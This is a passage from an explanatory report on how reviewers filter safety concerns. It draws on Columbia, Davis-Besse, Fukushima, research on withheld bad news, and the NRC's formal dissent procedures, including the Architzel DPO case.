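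The managers' action was closest to a return in the table of filters above. They objected that the request had come by the wrong route and that nobody with the right standing had made it. But they did not send it back to the people who had asked, or tell them which route to use. Rocha had also asked a manager on 19 January whether the crew would inspect the wing, and he never got a reply.

### A finding made without the pictures

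The Debris Assessment Team concluded that the damage did not threaten the flight. The engineers used a formula called Crater, which predicts how deeply debris will dig into a tile. Its developers had tested it on pieces of up to 3 cubic inches, but the foam was about 1,200 cubic inches, four hundred times as large. Crater predicted a gouge deeper than the tile itself. The engineers discounted this result because Crater had overestimated damage in tests and did not account for a tougher layer at the base of each tile.

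For the carbon panels, the engineers used a similar formula based on tests with ice. It suggested that debris would break through at angles above 15 degrees. The foam hit the panels in only one scenario, at 21 degrees. The engineers still judged that the panels would survive, because foam is less dense than ice.

On 24 January they presented the tile analysis to Don McCormack, who ran the engineering support room, and stressed how uncertain it was. An hour later McCormack summarised it aloud for the Mission Management Team without the charts. He mentioned the uncertainty, but when Ham asked whether the damage would only mean repairs between flights, McCormack agreed. Nobody asked to see the analysis. The official minutes, which Ham signed, left out the discussion of the debris, although a log entry that morning gave the conclusion.

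On 26 January Rocha pointed out that Ham might think the work was complete when one case was still open, and McCormack corrected the impression at the next meeting. By then the engineers had finished the last case, and Rocha had accepted that it showed no danger. On 27 January a manager asked several engineers at Johnson whether they agreed with the conclusion. They all did, although most of the structural engineers there still wanted pictures.

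Columbia is therefore a mixed case. Managers filtered out the request for pictures, and the engineers then dismissed the danger using an analysis that the pictures might have corrected. Investigators could see exactly where the dismissal went wrong because the engineers had stated their method and result.

NASA had another chance to get the pictures on 29 January, when William Readdy, its head of space flight, discussed an offer of military imagery. Because the managers had concluded that there was no safety issue, he accepted the offer only at low priority and provided it did not interfere with anything else, and nobody took any pictures.

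Engineers also filtered information. Bob Daugherty, a landing-gear specialist at NASA's Langley Research Center, simulated a landing with two flat tyres. He sent the favourable results to a wide group, including Rocha, but shared the most unfavourable result only with his managers and selected engineers at Johnson. None of the results reached the Mission Management Team.

### The case for the shuttle managers

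Foam had hit shuttles on earlier flights and caused only repairable damage, and a formal review before the previous mission had accepted the risk. Schomburg, whom the managers trusted, told them that pictures were unnecessary, although his expertise was in tiles, not carbon panels. Hale had called an official who was not the designated contact, and Austin had described his own call as information gathering. Ham reasonably asked who wanted the pictures and why, but she made a mistake by stopping the request before she had found the people who could tell her.

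It is also unclear whether pictures would have saved the crew. The engineers themselves found no alternative path back to Earth that would have substantially reduced the heating around the damage. Furniss, reporting for Flightglobal while the Columbia Accident Investigation Board was still at work, wrote that it was unknown whether images would have changed the outcome. But the managers acted without investigating that question. Nobody in the flight's chain of command had the security clearance to know what military cameras could show, and the board found no evidence that anyone had asked about the quality or cost of the pictures.

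NASA later adopted a formal dissent procedure, but it has since had to examine its culture again. On 5 June 2024 Boeing's Starliner capsule carried two astronauts to the International Space Station on a test flight that NASA had planned to last eight to fourteen days. The capsule developed propulsion faults and lost some of its ability to manoeuvre, and the astronauts were stuck in space for months. Investigators finished their report in November 2025, according to Space & Defense's *NASA Releases Report on Starliner Crewed Flight Test Investigation*, and NASA released it in February 2026. According to Astronomy's *NASA report declares Starliner incident a type A mishap* (2026), the investigators blamed NASA's leadership and culture as well as the hardware.

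Blaming an agency's culture does not, on its own, show whether a particular manager stopped a particular objection, whether the dissent procedure failed, or whether anyone tried to use it. NASASpaceflight (2026) reported that NASA had also retroactively classed the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category, some twenty months after launch.

### Davis-Besse and the missing shutdown order

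In 2001 another decision was delayed at Davis-Besse, the Ohio plant whose stuck valve had alarmed Bert Dunn in 1977. This time the reviewer was the regulator, the NRC. Metal tubes called nozzles pass through the steel lid of the reactor vessel, and that year cracked nozzles were found at Oconee, a plant in South Carolina. A crack around a nozzle could make it break off, and cooling water would escape through the hole. The NRC asked the operators of similar reactors to inspect their nozzles by 31 December 2001 or explain why they could safely wait. The plant had to shut down for the inspection, and Davis-Besse's licensee, FirstEnergy, wanted to postpone it until the plant stopped to refuel at the end of March.

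NRC staff had good reason to suspect a leak at Davis-Besse. All six other Babcock and Wilcox reactors had cracked and leaking nozzles, and a FirstEnergy manager agreed that Davis-Besse probably did too. A leak from the nozzles would have broken the plant's operating rules. But the NRC decided that it needed direct proof of one before it could order a shutdown on that ground, and it could not get the proof without a shutdown. The engineers who wanted pictures of Columbia later had much the same problem, because they needed evidence of damage to get the pictures that could have provided it.

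The staff instead drafted an order on the ground that the plant might be hazardous. They had no guidance for such an order, so they used the guidance for licence changes, which contained five safety principles. In mid-September they concluded that Davis-Besse met only one of the five, and they later decided that it probably met none. *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report to Congress by the General Accounting Office (GAO, now the Government Accountability Office), describes what happened to the order.

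At the end of November, the NRC told FirstEnergy that the order had gone to its commissioners and asked whether the company could do anything to change the agency's mind. The next day FirstEnergy offered to run the reactor seven degrees Fahrenheit cooler, to assign an operator to start emergency cooling if a nozzle failed, and to shut down by 16 February. The NRC accepted within days and dropped the order.

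The plant ran without incident until then. On 7 March 2002 FirstEnergy found that boric acid in the leaking coolant had eaten a cavity the size of a pineapple through the six-inch steel lid. Only a stainless steel lining less than a third of an inch thick still held back the coolant, and it had begun to bulge and crack.

### Reasons supplied a year later

The NRC's guidance required staff to document their decisions, including oral ones, in enough detail for outsiders to scrutinise them. GAO found no record of the meeting at which the agency decided to let the plant run past December, and no formal analysis of how the measures FirstEnergy offered would satisfy the safety principles. One NRC official regarded these measures as "window dressing". Staff did think a dedicated operator would reduce the risk, but after approving the delay they learned that FirstEnergy planned to give the task to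 someone with other duties.

In December 2001 the NRC told FirstEnergy that it would soon send its assessment. It sent the assessment in December 2002, nine months after the cavity was found. The four-page document did not fully explain how the plant had met the principles.

The risk calculation was also hard to reconstruct. The NRC put the yearly chance that a nozzle would fail and cause a leak at about 1 in 50. It then used FirstEnergy's estimate that such a leak had about a 1 in 370 chance of damaging the core. Multiplying the two gives the added risk of core damage:

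0.02 × 0.0027 = 0.000054 a year, or about 1 in 18,500.

Under the licence guidance, the NRC generally refused changes that added more than 1 in 100,000 a year to the risk, and this figure was over five times as high. Officials argued that the risk was acceptable because it would last only seven weeks, and that they had allowed much higher risks at other plants. The agency's written assessment put the risk for the seven weeks at about 1 in 200,000, though scaling the yearly figure to seven weeks gives roughly 1 in 140,000. Both numbers are higher than the 1 in 2 million that NRC guidance suggested for temporarily relaxing a plant's operating rules. Officials later denied using the 1 in 200,000 figure, but GAO found nothing in the files to support them. GAO's consultants added that the estimate left out corrosion and was so uncertain that its value was questionable.

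The lack of records also made it impossible to settle an accusation about the NRC's motive. On 30 December 2002 the agency's inspector general, its internal watchdog, reported that the decision had been driven in large part by a wish to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown. In *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse*, Meserve (2003) replied as chairman for all five commissioners, accepting one of the five findings in part and calling the others "unjustified, unfair, and misleading". The NRC released a point-by-point rebuttal with its *Notice to Editors* (2003) eleven days after the inspector general's report, although it had taken a year to explain the decision itself. GAO searched the files and could neither support nor refute the claim about money. If the NRC had acted for sound technical reasons, notes made in November 2001 would have been its best defence.

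In the NRC's defence, it set a firm date for the deferred inspection, the plant shut down on time, and the inspection found the damage. When managers asked the staff about running until February, some were worried, but none said that the cracks were likely to be bad enough to eject a nozzle. NIRS, an anti-nuclear campaign group, argued from the internal documents that the NRC had knowingly violated its own safety policies. GAO concluded that it could not judge whether the decision was reasonable because there was so little documentation. Travers (2004), replying to GAO as the NRC's executive director, complained of factual errors in its draft but agreed with many of the findings.

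NRC staff had also been worrying about a different danger, that a cracked nozzle might break off. They apparently thought that leaking coolant would turn to steam and leave acid too dry to corrode the lid. GAO's consultants thought they should have known better, because French plants had already dealt with this kind of corrosion. But the cavity had probably been growing for several years, so an inspection in December would have found most of it already there.

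Some signs of the corrosion had never reached a reviewer who could interpret them. The NRC's inspectors at the plant knew about clogged air monitors and acid deposits on the lid, but did not realise what these could mean and did not fully report them. FirstEnergy's staff did not always enter faults in the corrective action programme, because the person who found a fault often had to fix it. These people were in the same position as Mara when she first wondered whether a slow valve was worth mentioning.

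### Tokyo Electric's tsunami estimate

Tokyo Electric ran the Fukushima plant that a tsunami wrecked in 2011. In 2008, an internal estimate put a possible tsunami at about 15.7 metres, and the company sent the estimate out for further study. That looks like a deferral, much like what happened to Don Hallman's questions at Babcock and Wilcox, but it may also have been sensible, because the figure was a calculation and outside experts might have found an error in it.

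Fukushima is weaker evidence of filtering than Columbia or Davis-Besse because people dispute what the company's earlier meetings approved. Those meetings may have approved the estimate as a basis for new defences, in which case the study put an existing decision on hold, or managers may only have heard the figure without deciding anything. A decision record from each meeting would have prevented much of this dispute.

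### The concerns that inquiries never see

Investigators examined these decisions after a shuttle had broken up, a reactor lid had corroded and a nuclear plant had flooded, so they knew which concerns had turned out to matter. The managers had to decide without that knowledge. When Columbia's managers first discussed the debris on 21 January, they were also dealing with excess landing weight, a leaking water separator and a jammed camera. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board counted eight missed opportunities to discover the damage, but these were much easier to recognise after the accident.

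Inquiries rarely examine concerns that reviewers were right to set aside. Foam had damaged tiles on earlier shuttle flights that landed safely. Anyone who treated those strikes as a maintenance matter was right about the outcome, and no accident board reviewed their reasoning, though it may have been poor. Managers had learned from years of safe landings not to fear foam strikes, and that confidence contributed to the Columbia accident in 2003.

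Davis-Besse had no accident, but a hole in its reactor lid brought it to GAO's attention. NRC officials defended their process by saying they used it for about 1,500 licensing decisions a year. The decision to let Davis-Besse keep running could have been a rare lapse, or it could have been one of many poorly documented decisions, exposed only because of the hole.

Like the hospital inquiries, these cases show how a concern can stall, but not how often concerns stall or whether organisations that filter less are safer. To find out, researchers would need a sample that included concerns that came to nothing, which they cannot draw where reviewers kept no record of what they filtered out.

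## Why do reviewers filter concerns, and what is lost when they keep no record?

In 2006 a European consumer goods firm with about 50,000 employees began inviting staff to submit suggestions through an online form, and the system recorded what managers did with each one, including those they turned down. The suggestions were business ideas rather than safety concerns. *Corporate hierarchy and vertical information flow inside the firm* (Reitzig and Maciejovsky, 2015) used these records to study which suggestions middle managers passed up to their superiors.

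Employees sent in 22,958 valid proposals before the scheme ended in May 2008. In the 9,765 cases that Reitzig and Maciejovsky analysed, 110 middle managers made the first assessment, an average of about 89 each. Company-wide, managers approved roughly half of the proposals they assessed. They sent about a third of all proposals up to their superiors and kept the other approved ideas, which were only of local use. If they had sent everything up, their superiors would have had about three times as much to read, half of it ideas that someone closer to the business thought irrelevant. Safety reviewers with a full queue face the same problem, though overload does not explain the delay at Babcock and Wilcox, where memos like Dunn's were rare.

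When a middle manager screened an idea and judged it irrelevant, it left the process and nobody checked the judgement. Of the 12,519 proposals that the researchers could match to a main business unit, 1,351 (about 11 per cent) had still received no assessment when the scheme closed. The researchers could count these only because the company had logged each proposal on arrival.

### How a chain of careful reviewers loses warnings

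A reviewer can stop a concern that deserved attention or pass on one that did not. Economists call these errors of omission and commission, and in safety work they are missed warnings and false alarms. Suppose three reviewers sit in a chain, and each passes on 80 per cent of the real warnings they receive and 30 per cent of the mistaken ones. A warning reaches the top manager only if all three pass it on, so 51 per cent of real warnings get through (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8), as do about 3 per cent of mistaken ones (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3). The chain saves much of the manager's time but loses about half of the real warnings, even though each reviewer passes on most of those they receive.

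In 1986 the economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz predicted that sensible managers would compensate for this by sending more doubtful cases upward as the hierarchy gets taller, because they know someone above will check the decision. Reitzig and Maciejovsky found instead that middle managers in more hierarchical business units passed fewer ideas up, and one extra manager at the second-highest level was associated with roughly 10 per cent fewer. Hierarchy had no such effect on ideas that the managers could pursue themselves with local colleagues. The researchers tested several other explanations, but they compared only three business units, so some unmeasured difference between the units could still account for the result.

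They then tried to isolate the cause in an experiment with 60 students at a European university. Each student played a middle manager who saw ten ideas in every round and had enough money to check six of them precisely. Some rounds had one superior and some had two. One group paid a fine whenever they forwarded a bad idea to a superior. Another paid a charge for every idea they forwarded, good or bad, which represented the time a manager spends answering questions about it. Adding a second superior made almost no difference to the students who risked a fine, but those who paid the charge forwarded about two fewer of the ten ideas when there was a second superior.

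The researchers chose the size of both penalties and set them so that students earned more by passing less information up, so the experiment cannot measure how much real managers mind criticism or paperwork. But it suggests that inconvenience can keep people from passing on information even when nobody is afraid. Mara's supervisor might believe her about the valve and still not pass on her concern, to avoid a week of questions.

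### Holding back bad news

Unlike most business suggestions, safety concerns are usually bad news. In 1970 the psychologists Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser named the reluctance to pass on bad news the MUM effect, from "keeping Mum about Undesirable Messages". According to The Decision Lab's *The MUM Effect*, they wanted to know whether bad news alone could produce this reluctance, even when the two people had no history and the messenger faced no obvious punishment. Volunteers took a telephone message for another participant, who was to call home about either good or bad news. They were more willing to tell him which it was when the news was good.

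In the field experiment *Reluctance to transmit bad news when the recipient is unknown* (1979), researchers "lost" postcards on public transport in Paris, Madrid, London, Geneva and Frankfurt. Strangers returned more cards that carried good news than cards that carried bad news, but only when the message was important, and not in Madrid. The finders had no reason to fear an addressee they would never meet. The result is worrying for safety because important messages are the ones that need to arrive.

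*It's More Than Self-Presentation* reports a later experiment with 309 people, which varied the news and how the recipient made contact (in person, by text or by email). People were most reluctant to pass on bad news, whatever the channel. A private fear of upsetting the recipient explained this reluctance better than a wish to look good, the explanation earlier work had favoured. *Breaking Good and Bad News* (Dibble and Levine, 2010) describes the MUM effect as robust. But these experiments mostly put people in brief contact with someone who had no power over them, whereas a reviewer usually has to take the bad news to a boss.

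In laboratory experiments in 1974, Charles O'Reilly and Karlene Roberts found that what people left out of a message depended on whether they were sending it up, down or across a hierarchy, and on how much they trusted the recipient. Other studies from that period, including one by the same pair, found that subordinates played down negative information when reporting to superiors. *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin, 2003) concludes from this literature that people seem to filter most when they want promotion or distrust their supervisor, though it notes that the evidence is inconsistent.

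Their own study asked 40 full-time employees, all recruited from part-time MBA classes, about times they had kept quiet at work. Thirty-four, or 85 per cent, had at least once felt unable to raise an issue they thought important with a superior. Some gave more than one reason. Thirty per cent feared a label such as "troublemaker" or "complainer", 27.5 per cent feared damaging a relationship, 25 per cent thought speaking up would be useless, and 20 per cent did not want to get somebody else into trouble. Retaliation, which 22.5 per cent feared, is the only one of these reasons that laws against retaliation address.

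People who thought speaking up was useless had often learned this from a reviewer. One man at an electronics firm said his colleagues all shared his frustration with a faulty system, but nobody in the Texas office was responding. Another asked about his superiors, "If they are not hearing – how hard do you push?" A reviewer who leaves one concern unanswered may therefore never hear the next one. Of the 34 people who had kept quiet, 26 believed that colleagues knew about the same issue and were just as uncomfortable raising it, so a manager who hears no concerns cannot assume that nobody has noticed a problem.

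Milliken and colleagues studied fairly young people, many of them in finance and consulting, who were recalling past events. Few of the issues involved physical danger, and an engineer at a reactor might speak up sooner, or might have more to lose. But the participants' reasons for staying silent also apply to reviewers, because nearly every reviewer has a boss. In a survey of 845 line managers, cited in NYU Stern's *Sounds of Silence*, only 29 per cent of first-level supervisors, who are often the first to hear a concern, thought their organisation encouraged employees to express opinions openly. Elizabeth Morrison, Kelly See and Caitlin Pan later ran a laboratory experiment and two employee surveys, one of them among healthcare workers. According to NYU Stern's summary, feeling they had little power relative to others at work was a key reason people withheld concerns.

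### Structure and culture

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan described how a warning can lose its force even when everyone is willing to pass it on. She studied how NASA came to launch the space shuttle that broke apart in January 1986 after rubber seals failed in one of its booster rockets. She used the term "structural secrecy" for the way an organisation's structure keeps people from knowing things. Specialists understand only their part of the work, and people at each level shorten what they send to the next, so senior people receive the conclusion without the doubts behind it. Vaughan also argued that engineers and managers, most of whom were following the rules, had seen damaged seals on earlier flights, judged the damage acceptable each time, and so gradually came to accept more of it.

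Columbia's managers seem to fit this account closely. They heard the debris analysis only in summary, and years of harmless foam strikes had made another one look routine. But the board that investigated Columbia drew on Vaughan's work, and she helped with its report, so its findings are not an independent test of her theory. Her account can also make managers seem less responsible than they were. The night before Challenger's launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters argued against flying in such cold weather, and their own managers, who had heard the warning in full, overruled them. Structural secrecy better explains why NASA's most senior launch officials never learned of the argument.

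Another sociologist, Ron Westrum, sorted organisations by how they treat people who bring bad news. In those he called pathological, leaders use information as personal power and punish the messenger. Bureaucratic ones expect information to go through the proper channels and neglect a messenger who does not fit. Generative ones act on bad news and train people to bring it. Most of the filtering in the accident cases looks bureaucratic, since nobody punished Dunn or Rocha.

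The label is less useful for explaining a company's behaviour. If observers call a company bureaucratic because it neglected someone who raised a concern, they cannot then use its bureaucratic culture to explain the neglect. The same organisation can also treat similar concerns differently. Babcock and Wilcox left Hallman's questions unanswered for months, then settled much the same concern quickly after the accident at Three Mile Island. Its culture can hardly have changed that fast, but its managers now had an accident to respond to.

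### Three concerns at 6 per cent each

Suppose reviewers are honest, unafraid and good at arithmetic, and act whenever the chance of a serious fault is above 20 per cent. They can still miss a fault if each of them sees only part of the evidence.

Suppose that at Mara's plant, 2 per cent of valves like hers have a serious fault, which makes the odds of a fault 2 to 98, or 1 to 49. Mara tells her supervisor that the valve is closing more slowly. A storekeeper tells the purchasing manager that the latest seals for these valves feel stiffer than the old ones. An operator tells the shift manager that a valve of the same type jammed on a frosty night at his previous plant. Each concern is three times as common when a valve is faulty as when it is sound, so each triples the odds of a fault.

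| Concerns taken into account | Odds of a serious fault | Chance of a serious fault |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 49 | 2% |
| One | 3 to 49 | 6% |
| Two | 9 to 49 | 16% |
| Three | 27 to 49 | 36% |

The supervisor, the purchasing manager and the shift manager each hear one concern, work out a 6 per cent chance and set it aside, which is the right decision given what each of them knows. Anyone who had heard all three concerns would have worked out a 36 per cent chance and stopped the restart. An investigator who questioned the three reviewers separately would find no bad decision.

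Even two of the three concerns together fall short of the threshold, so the last reviewer needs to know about the other two. Logging them under "valve timing", "stores" and "staff conversations" would probably not help, because nobody would think to read the entries together. The supervisor could have prevented the miss by filing a note under the type of valve, saying that he had set the concern aside as too weak on its own and would reopen it if anyone reported another problem with that type.

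This gain depends on the concerns resting on separate evidence. If the storekeeper and the operator had only heard about Mara's test over lunch and were repeating her worry, their concerns would add nothing, and the chance would stay at 6 per cent however many people repeated it. If their evidence partly overlapped with hers, the chance would rise, but by less. For example, if Mara's concern tripled the odds but the other two each raised them by only half, the chance would be about 12 per cent, still too low to act on. To pass the threshold, each of the other two would have to roughly double the odds.

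Reviewers can easily mistake repeated concerns for independent confirmation. The three requests for photographs of Columbia all started from the same foam strike, so they were not three separate signs of a damaged wing. At Babcock and Wilcox, Kelly and Dunn both reasoned from the incident at Davis-Besse. Carl Michelson's more general report on small leaks probably gave the company more information than another memo about Davis-Besse would have. Reviewers can tell whether concerns are independent only if the record gives the basis for each one as well as its conclusion. Otherwise, a shared record could lead them to treat three reports of the same slow valve as separate evidence and shut down a reactor unnecessarily.

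### The price of acting on more warnings

If stopping the plant prevents the loss, it is worth doing when the chance of a fault multiplied by the loss exceeds the cost of stopping. A threshold of 20 per cent therefore implies that the loss is five times the cost of stopping. Damage to a reactor core would cost far more than five times as much as a stop, so the threshold should be much lower, but lowering it also produces more false alarms.

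Suppose that 20 of 1,000 valves are faulty, and that the three employees, working from separate evidence, each raise a concern about 60 per cent of the faulty valves and 20 per cent of the sound ones. This is the same three-to-one ratio as in the example.

| The plant stops when it has received | Faulty valves caught, out of 20 | Needless stops, out of 980 sound valves |
|---|---|---|
| At least one concern | 19 | 478 |
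| At least two concerns | 13 | 102 |
| All three concerns | 4 | 8 |

Reviewers who cannot see each other's concerns can either act on every concern, and stop the plant needlessly for almost half of the sound valves, or act on none and miss every faulty valve. With a shared record, they can also use the rules in the table's two lower rows. If missing a faulty valve costs five times as much as a stop, the cheapest rule in the table is to wait for all three concerns. If it costs fifty times as much, the cheapest rule is to act on two, and if it costs a hundred times as much, to act on any one.

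Waiting for all three still misses 16 of the 20 faulty valves, and it would miss more than 19 if employees kept half of their concerns to themselves. The percentages here are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones for concerns like these. A plant that recorded its filtered concerns, and later checked which valves failed, could begin to estimate them.

Reviewers also have options between stopping the plant and doing nothing. Mara's supervisor might not be able to justify delaying the restart for a 6 per cent chance of a fault, but he could have someone chill a spare valve overnight and time it in the morning. A simple test like this can be worth doing even when the chance of a fault is much too low to justify a shutdown, and it adds new evidence instead of another opinion about the old evidence.

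Keeping the record also takes time. The three employees in the example would raise about 624 concerns over the 1,000 valves, almost all about valves with nothing wrong. At five minutes each, the notes would take 52 hours to write, and searching them for a pattern would take more time. The students who were charged for every idea passed fewer upward, and reviewers might do the same if they had to complete a long form for each concern. They could also avoid the form by settling more concerns in conversation, which would leave no record for anyone else to find.

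## What formal channels do nuclear regulators and plants use now, and what must each record?

The NRC expects its own staff to settle most disagreements by talking. An NRC engineer who thinks a safety analysis is wrong should first raise it with a supervisor or the managers responsible for the analysis. The NRC's rules on formal dissent (NRC, 2023) set no time limit for these conversations and do not require anyone to track them or write them down. If the conversations work as the NRC hopes, most disagreements will end without a record.

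Under the NRC's open door policy, any employee can discuss any work-related concern with any supervisor or manager in the agency, however senior. A separate directive, number 10.160, governs the policy. The NRC's rules on formal dissent describe it as another way to discuss a concern, and require no form, deadline or written answer.

Staff who still disagree can use one of two written procedures, non-concurrence for a draft or a differing professional opinion (DPO) for a position the NRC has already taken. The current directive on non-concurrence dates from November 2020, and the one on DPOs from July 2023. The NRC announces later amendments separately, so anyone using either text in 2026 needs to check for them.

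### Objecting to a draft

Before the NRC issues an official document, the draft goes to a list of people who each sign to show they agree with it. Suppose an NRC engineer, Owen, is on the list for a letter accepting the valve tests at Mara's plant. He thinks the tests should cover freezing weather, and his supervisor has not persuaded him otherwise.

Owen can file a non-concurrence because he is on the list. The document's author, contributors and assigned reviewers can also file one. Other employees need management's permission, and contractors cannot file. Under the procedure in NRC (2020), Owen uses a form to describe his objection, its effect on the agency's work and his proposed alternative. The manager of the differing views programme checks that he is eligible, gives the case a number and lists it on an internal website. If she rejects his submission, she must explain why in writing,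 and he can appeal to the director of the Office of Enforcement, which runs the programme.

Owen's supervisor then reads and signs the form. A senior executive, normally the one directly above the person who will sign the letter, makes the decision. This executive appoints a coordinator to handle the review neutrally, but may take on that job himself. The objection therefore goes one level higher but stays with the managers responsible for the letter.

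How much the executive has to write depends on whether Owen ticks the box on his form asking for a written evaluation. If he does, the coordinator must agree a summary of the issues with him and record the agency's reasons in enough detail for an independent reader to follow them, even if the decision is to do nothing. If Owen does not ask, the executive only has to sign the form to confirm that he considered the objection, so a later reader might never learn why he rejected it.

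The completed form goes back to everyone on the list, and people who have already agreed to the letter can change their minds. This helps when each reviewer has only part of the evidence. If a colleague on the list has heard about the valve that jammed on a frosty night, Owen's form gives her a reason to mention it.

The review has no fixed deadline, and its timing depends on when the letter is due. The letter normally cannot be issued until the review is finished, but in rare cases its signer can issue it sooner after coordinating with the director of the Office of Enforcement. The NRC keeps the form for as long as it keeps the letter, and most NRC staff can read the form. Managers decide whether to publish it, but members of the public can request it under the Freedom of Information Act.

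The directive provides no appeal against the outcome, but Owen can submit the same objection as a DPO once the letter is out. For example, a dispute about Grand Gulf, a nuclear plant in Mississippi, went through non-concurrence before the NRC appointed a panel to review it as DPO-2017-009. The dispute was over how seriously to rate a loss of the cooling that removes heat from the fuel after shutdown.

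Owen can also ask to come off the list because he disagrees with the letter. The NRC then removes his signature block from the official copy, which shows only the names of people who agreed, and the non-concurrence rules don't apply. His supervisor must tell the signer and the others on the list about his disagreement before the letter goes out, but the NRC doesn't require the supervisor to do this in writing.

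The NRC forbids managers to take someone off a document's sign-off list to stop them filing a non-concurrence, but it cannot easily detect a supervisor who hints that coming off the list would be simpler. If an employee files a non-concurrence form and then drops the objection, the NRC keeps the form for internal use but removes any sign of the objection from the document's signature page.

### Contesting a settled position

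Employees and contractors can use the NRC's Differing Professional Opinion (DPO) programme to dispute technical, legal and policy positions that the NRC has already set out in an official document. The programme does not accept anonymous submissions, though these may go to investigators or to the staff who handle outside allegations. An employee who wants to remain unnamed can ask a manager to submit the DPO for them. The programme also rejects issues that someone has already raised, unless there is significant new information.

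| Step | Who is responsible | Goal, in business days |
|---|---|---|
| Screening | The programme manager and the director of the Office of Enforcement | 10 |
| Rapid resolution, if they try it | The programme manager, with the submitter and the decision-maker | 10 |
| Appointing a panel | The same director and programme manager, with the decision-maker and the submitter | 10 |
| Panel report | Normally three experts | 75 |
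| Decision | Normally the head of the office or region that issued the disputed document | 30 |
| Total | | 135 |

These periods are goals, and the director can extend the total. The total is 27 weeks, or 189 calendar days, almost the same as the 190-day goal the NRC used in 2008. The NRC's earlier rules allowed 120 days, with extensions for complex cases (NRC, 2004). All of these periods would be too long to help Owen if the letter allowed a reactor to restart on Friday. If an issue seems to pose an immediate danger, the programme manager alerts senior management and the commissioners, who can act without waiting for the panel.

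The 2023 revision added rapid resolution to the DPO process, which non-concurrence already had. The programme manager brings the submitter and the decision-maker together, sometimes with technical staff or lawyers, to seek an agreement. If they reach one, the responsible managers describe it in an email to the submitter, who withdraws the DPO. Otherwise the case continues through the full process.

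An agreement reached in two weeks may do more for safety than a panel report that arrives six months later. But with an agreement, nobody independent has examined the issue, and a junior engineer may find it hard to hold out against a senior manager in a meeting. Colleagues also find it harder to learn from the case, because the NRC keeps the files of withdrawn differing professional opinions (DPOs) but does not post them on the internal website where staff can look up closed cases.

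If there is no agreement, the panel normally includes someone from the submitter's list of suggestions. Its chair must not be the submitter's supervisor, and as far as possible its members should not have helped to form the disputed position. The panel writes a summary of the issues and asks the submitter to agree to it. It may not consider the submitter's motives or qualifications, and it needs permission to go beyond the agreed issues.

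The panel only advises, and the decision-maker can reject its report. The head of an office therefore judges that office's own work. As a safeguard, both the report and the decision must give reasons that an independent reader can understand, so anyone with access to the file can see where they differ. If the decision calls for further work, the decision-maker assigns it in a separate memo, and managers must set completion dates.

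An employee has 15 business days to appeal to the executive director for operations, the NRC's most senior staff manager, or to the commissioners if the office reports directly to them. The NRC aims to complete an appeal within a further 77 business days, and the result is final. Contractors cannot appeal.

The case file must contain the submission, the memo appointing the panel, the panel's report, the decision and any appeal papers. The NRC restricts access while the case is open and keeps the file for 30 years. Managers consider the submitter's wishes when deciding whether to publish it.

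On the DPO form, the submitter must also name the people with whom they informally discussed the disagreement and give approximate dates, or explain why no discussion was possible. This shows which managers knew of the concern and roughly when. But submitters provide these details only after informal discussion has failed, so if a manager talks someone out of an objection, there is no form.

### One file, from submission to appeal

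On 1 October 2008 Ralph Architzel, a senior reactor engineer at the NRC, submitted a DPO arguing that the agency was being too demanding. His case shows that staff can use the programme when they think the agency is asking for too much, as well as when they think it has underestimated a danger.

The dispute concerned what happens after a pipe breaks in a pressurised water reactor. The emergency pumps eventually have to reuse water that has collected in a sump at the bottom of the building, and debris could clog the screens over the sump. In 2004 the NRC required licensees to analyse this danger and modify their plants where necessary. Most made major changes, including installing new screens. Architzel thought these changes had dealt with the most serious risks and that the NRC should close the issue. Instead, reviewers kept asking licensees for more proof, using criteria the NRC had written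 after the licensees had done the work.

NRC's *DPO-2008-001* (2010) lists ten documents, totalling 70 pages, that the agency released in June 2010. They run from Architzel's submission to the final decision on his appeal.

Eric Leeds, who ran the office responsible for reactors, appointed the panel on 4 November 2008. Architzel suggested one of its three members. In *Ad Hoc Review Panel* (2008), Leeds told the panel to meet Architzel, write down his concerns for him to check, and compare his alternative with the existing approach. He also asked for monthly progress reports and warned against "hallway talk" about the case.

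The panel reported on 19 March 2009. The decision was due on 14 April, but Leeds issued it on 27 May, six weeks late. He had asked the panel to email him if it needed an extension. The index lists no such request, so a reader cannot tell from it whether anyone approved the delay.

The executive director, R. W. Borchardt, made the final ruling. *Decision on Differing Professional Opinion Appeal Concerning Closure Process* (Borchardt, 2009) also summarises the earlier stages, so a reader can follow what happened to each of Architzel's main arguments.

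| Architzel's argument | The panel's answer |
|---|---|
| The review concentrated on compliance instead of the underlying danger | True, but appropriate, because meeting the rules is presumed to keep a plant adequately safe |
| Staff had disregarded the commissioners' guidance to use realistic scenarios | Not so, because staff were not assessing every possible scenario |
| The process was inefficient | True, but it had still made plants safer |
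| The NRC should use estimates of risk to judge whether plants had done enough | Extremely difficult with so much uncertainty, and it might lead to more modifications |
| The NRC should look again at the risk in boiling water reactors, the other main type | True |

Leeds largely followed the panel, but he also asked his staff to consider whether they could leave out improbable scenarios and to draw lessons from the review so far. Architzel appealed on 18 June. Leeds replied in a one-page statement that the appeal contained nothing new that would change his decision. Borchardt met Architzel in October and ruled on 20 November, almost fourteen months after the original submission. He saw no compelling reason to change course, but he was "not pleased" with how long the NRC had taken over the sump issue and ordered staff to apply the lessons to future cases.

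The file also records a dispute about what Architzel had claimed. In his appeal, he denied agreeing to a statement of his concerns that described the remaining risk as insignificant. He said he had meant that the new equipment had dealt with the most significant risks. If he was right, the panel had assessed a bolder claim that was easier to reject. Borchardt did not rule on this complaint in his letter, but his staff wrote a new summary of the concerns and went through it with Architzel. Under the 2023 rules, the panel must include the agreed summary in its report, though it can proceed without the submitter's agreement if the submitter does not respond within ten business days.

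Borchardt mentions that Architzel offered "additional insights" when he met Leeds in April, but does not describe them. The index ends with the appeal decision, so it does not show whether staff finished the work that Leeds and Borchardt ordered. NRC now requires staff to file follow-up documents in the same folder under the case number. Borchardt set no specific condition for reopening the matter, so only the programme's general rule about significant new information applies.

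Even so, Architzel's file is far more informative than the NRC's records of its 2001 decision on Davis-Besse, in which auditors could find no account of the crucial meeting. A reader of Architzel's file who thinks Borchardt was wrong can identify the step in the reasoning they reject. NRC's *DPO-2008-002* (2010) lists a similar sequence, in which a three-page submission led to a fifteen-page panel report, a decision and an appeal. But both files were published, and published files may not be typical.

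### Channels inside a plant

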